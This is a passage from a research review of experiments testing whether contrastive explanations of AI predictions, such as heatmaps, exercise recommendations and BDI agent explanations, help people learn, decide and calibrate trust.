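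The fully lit photographs contained everything that the highlighted ones did, so the highlights probably helped by directing attention. But Wang and Vasconcelos do not report the number of students or any uncertainty for these figures, and no group saw an ordinary heatmap for a single class. The result is evidence that SCOUT's regions are useful for teaching, but it does not show that contrast made them useful. Vandenhende and colleagues ran a similar teaching test with 155 two-species tasks, but they compared counterfactual methods only with one another, so their test does not show whether contrast helped either.

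### Better learning without better decisions

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, measured participants' learning and decisions in one experiment. Participants chose which of seven exercises was best for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI suggested pilates. The one-sided explanation listed the reasons for pilates. According to the contrastive one, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

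The contrastive text started from the difference between the linear scores of two exercises, calculated as for zebra and horse. GPT-4 then turned that difference into prose.

The analysis covered 628 US adults in five groups. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with the AI, then five more alone. One group answered all the questions without the AI. The AI was right 71.4% of the time. In the contrastive groups, the foil was a model's prediction of what people would choose, a random exercise, or the participant's own choice, made before seeing the AI's suggestion.

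| Group | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, participant's own choice | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |

With the predicted foil, people learned more than with the one-sided explanation. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.60, or about 0.4 of a question out of five. Of the experiments here, this one gives the best evidence that contrast can help people learn. It used written explanations of facts about exercise, though, and tested people immediately afterwards, so it says little about heatmaps or lasting skill. (Comparisons with the group that had no AI may flatter the explanations slightly, because Buçinca and colleagues removed near-random performers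 only from the groups with AI.)

Decisions didn't improve in the same way. While the AI was available, accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with the one-sided explanation, a difference of −0.15 standard deviations (−0.39 to 0.10). Both groups did much better than people without AI, whose accuracy was 31%, but worse than they would have done by always accepting the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support answered 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without it.

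One likely reason is that the foil was also wrong whenever the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues point out that participants were then choosing between two poor options. They also cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. In a true-or-false task, the foil is right whenever the model is wrong. A contrastive explanation probably prevents mistakes much better when one of the two answers it compares is correct.

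### Preference and trust

People may like an explanation for reasons largely unrelated to what it helps them do. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt. Participants who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included trust, were more accurate overall, but they also followed its wrong advice more often.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation using self-reports. BDI agents are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The 104 people in the analysis read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no significant preference in the other two. The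 groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust for the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). Participants reported better understanding with contrastive explanations in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041). With six independent tests, at least one result below 0.05 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

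The trust result may have more to do with length than with contrast. The contrastive explanations were shorter because they left out whatever the fact and foil had in common. People who got no explanation trusted the systems about as much as those who got either kind, and in two scenarios were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read the full explanation. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce trust. The systems were trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would also have trusted one that made mistakes.

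Other studies also have mixed results. Winikoff reports that Omeiza and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding between ordinary and contrastive explanations of self-driving cars, but people given contrastive ones were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six explanations that differed in their contrast and in how much information they selected. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand, and the results varied with the person and the situation.

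### Whose foil?

A method may pick a different foil from the one the reader has in mind, even if Miller is right that people always ask contrastive questions. If a method compares zebra with the runner-up, horse, body shape gets a score of zero. A reader who was wondering about elephant might conclude that body shape doesn't matter, although it adds 2 to zebra's lead over elephant.

Something similar may have happened in one of Winikoff's pancake scenarios. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it now instead of waiting would have needed that fact. People preferred the full explanation in this scenario. Winikoff suggests the unexpected foil as the reason, but he didn't ask participants which alternative they had considered.

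Buçinca and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing random foils with predicted ones in the same format. People learned more with predicted foils, by 0.26 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.50), but the p-value was 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons, so this is only suggestive. Buçinca and colleagues think the difference would be larger in tasks where a random alternative is obviously bad, since most of the exercises in their study were at least reasonable choices.

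The predicted foil was a rough guess at what a reader had in mind. The human model that predicted it was trained on 100 answers from 20 people, who often disagreed. In a check on 50 other fictional people, it picked the same exercise as the expert model 60% of the time. When the two models agreed in the main experiment, the foil was the human model's second choice, but participants still read that "many people" would choose it.

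Participants whose own choices served as the foil scored slightly lower than those given predicted foils, though the difference was not significant (0.18 standard deviations, −0.07 to 0.43). They should have learned the most if matching the reader's foil were all that mattered, but the timing also differed. These participants had already committed to an answer when the AI responded, and they reported feeling less competent and less free to choose. Those who had picked the same exercise as the AI got a one-sided explanation, because there was nothing to contrast.

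Many methods for image classifiers avoid the problem by using the model's runner-up class as the foil. In the exercise task, the runner-up matched the predicted human foil only 62.7% of the time (60% to 65%). The figure could be quite different for photographs, and none of these experiments measured how often an image classifier's runner-up is the class a viewer has in mind.

None of these studies asked people for their foil without also making them choose an answer. A good test of Miller's claim would let people say what puzzled them, and let them say if they had no particular alternative in mind. It would then randomly give them an explanation with their own foil, another foil or no foil. If Miller is right that people always have a foil, those who name none should still benefit much more from some contrasts than from others.

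### Showing the evidence against a prediction

The contrastive explanations in the exercise experiment also showed weaknesses of the AI's suggestion, because they began with the foil's advantages. For the one-sided text, GPT-4 was instructed to leave out anything that made the suggested exercise less suitable. Part of the learning gain could therefore come from showing negative evidence. The group with random foils also read about the foil's advantages but learned little more than the one-sided group, which suggests that this information alone added little to learning. Keeping the foil and removing only the description of its advantages would be a cleaner test.

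For heatmaps, the equivalent would be to show one group both the red and the blue regions and another group only the red. None of the experiments above did this. The closest is a text sentiment study that *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses, in which some participants saw an explanation for the more likely label and others saw explanations for both. This is similar because, with only two labels, evidence for the rejected one is evidence against the prediction.

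The reanalysis also covers a study of deceptive texts, where all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The reanalysis concludes that the two tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can improve on what people manage without them, and recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For the quagga-like animal, viewers who had already noticed the stripes might learn more from seeing the plain hide marked in blue than the stripes marked in red.
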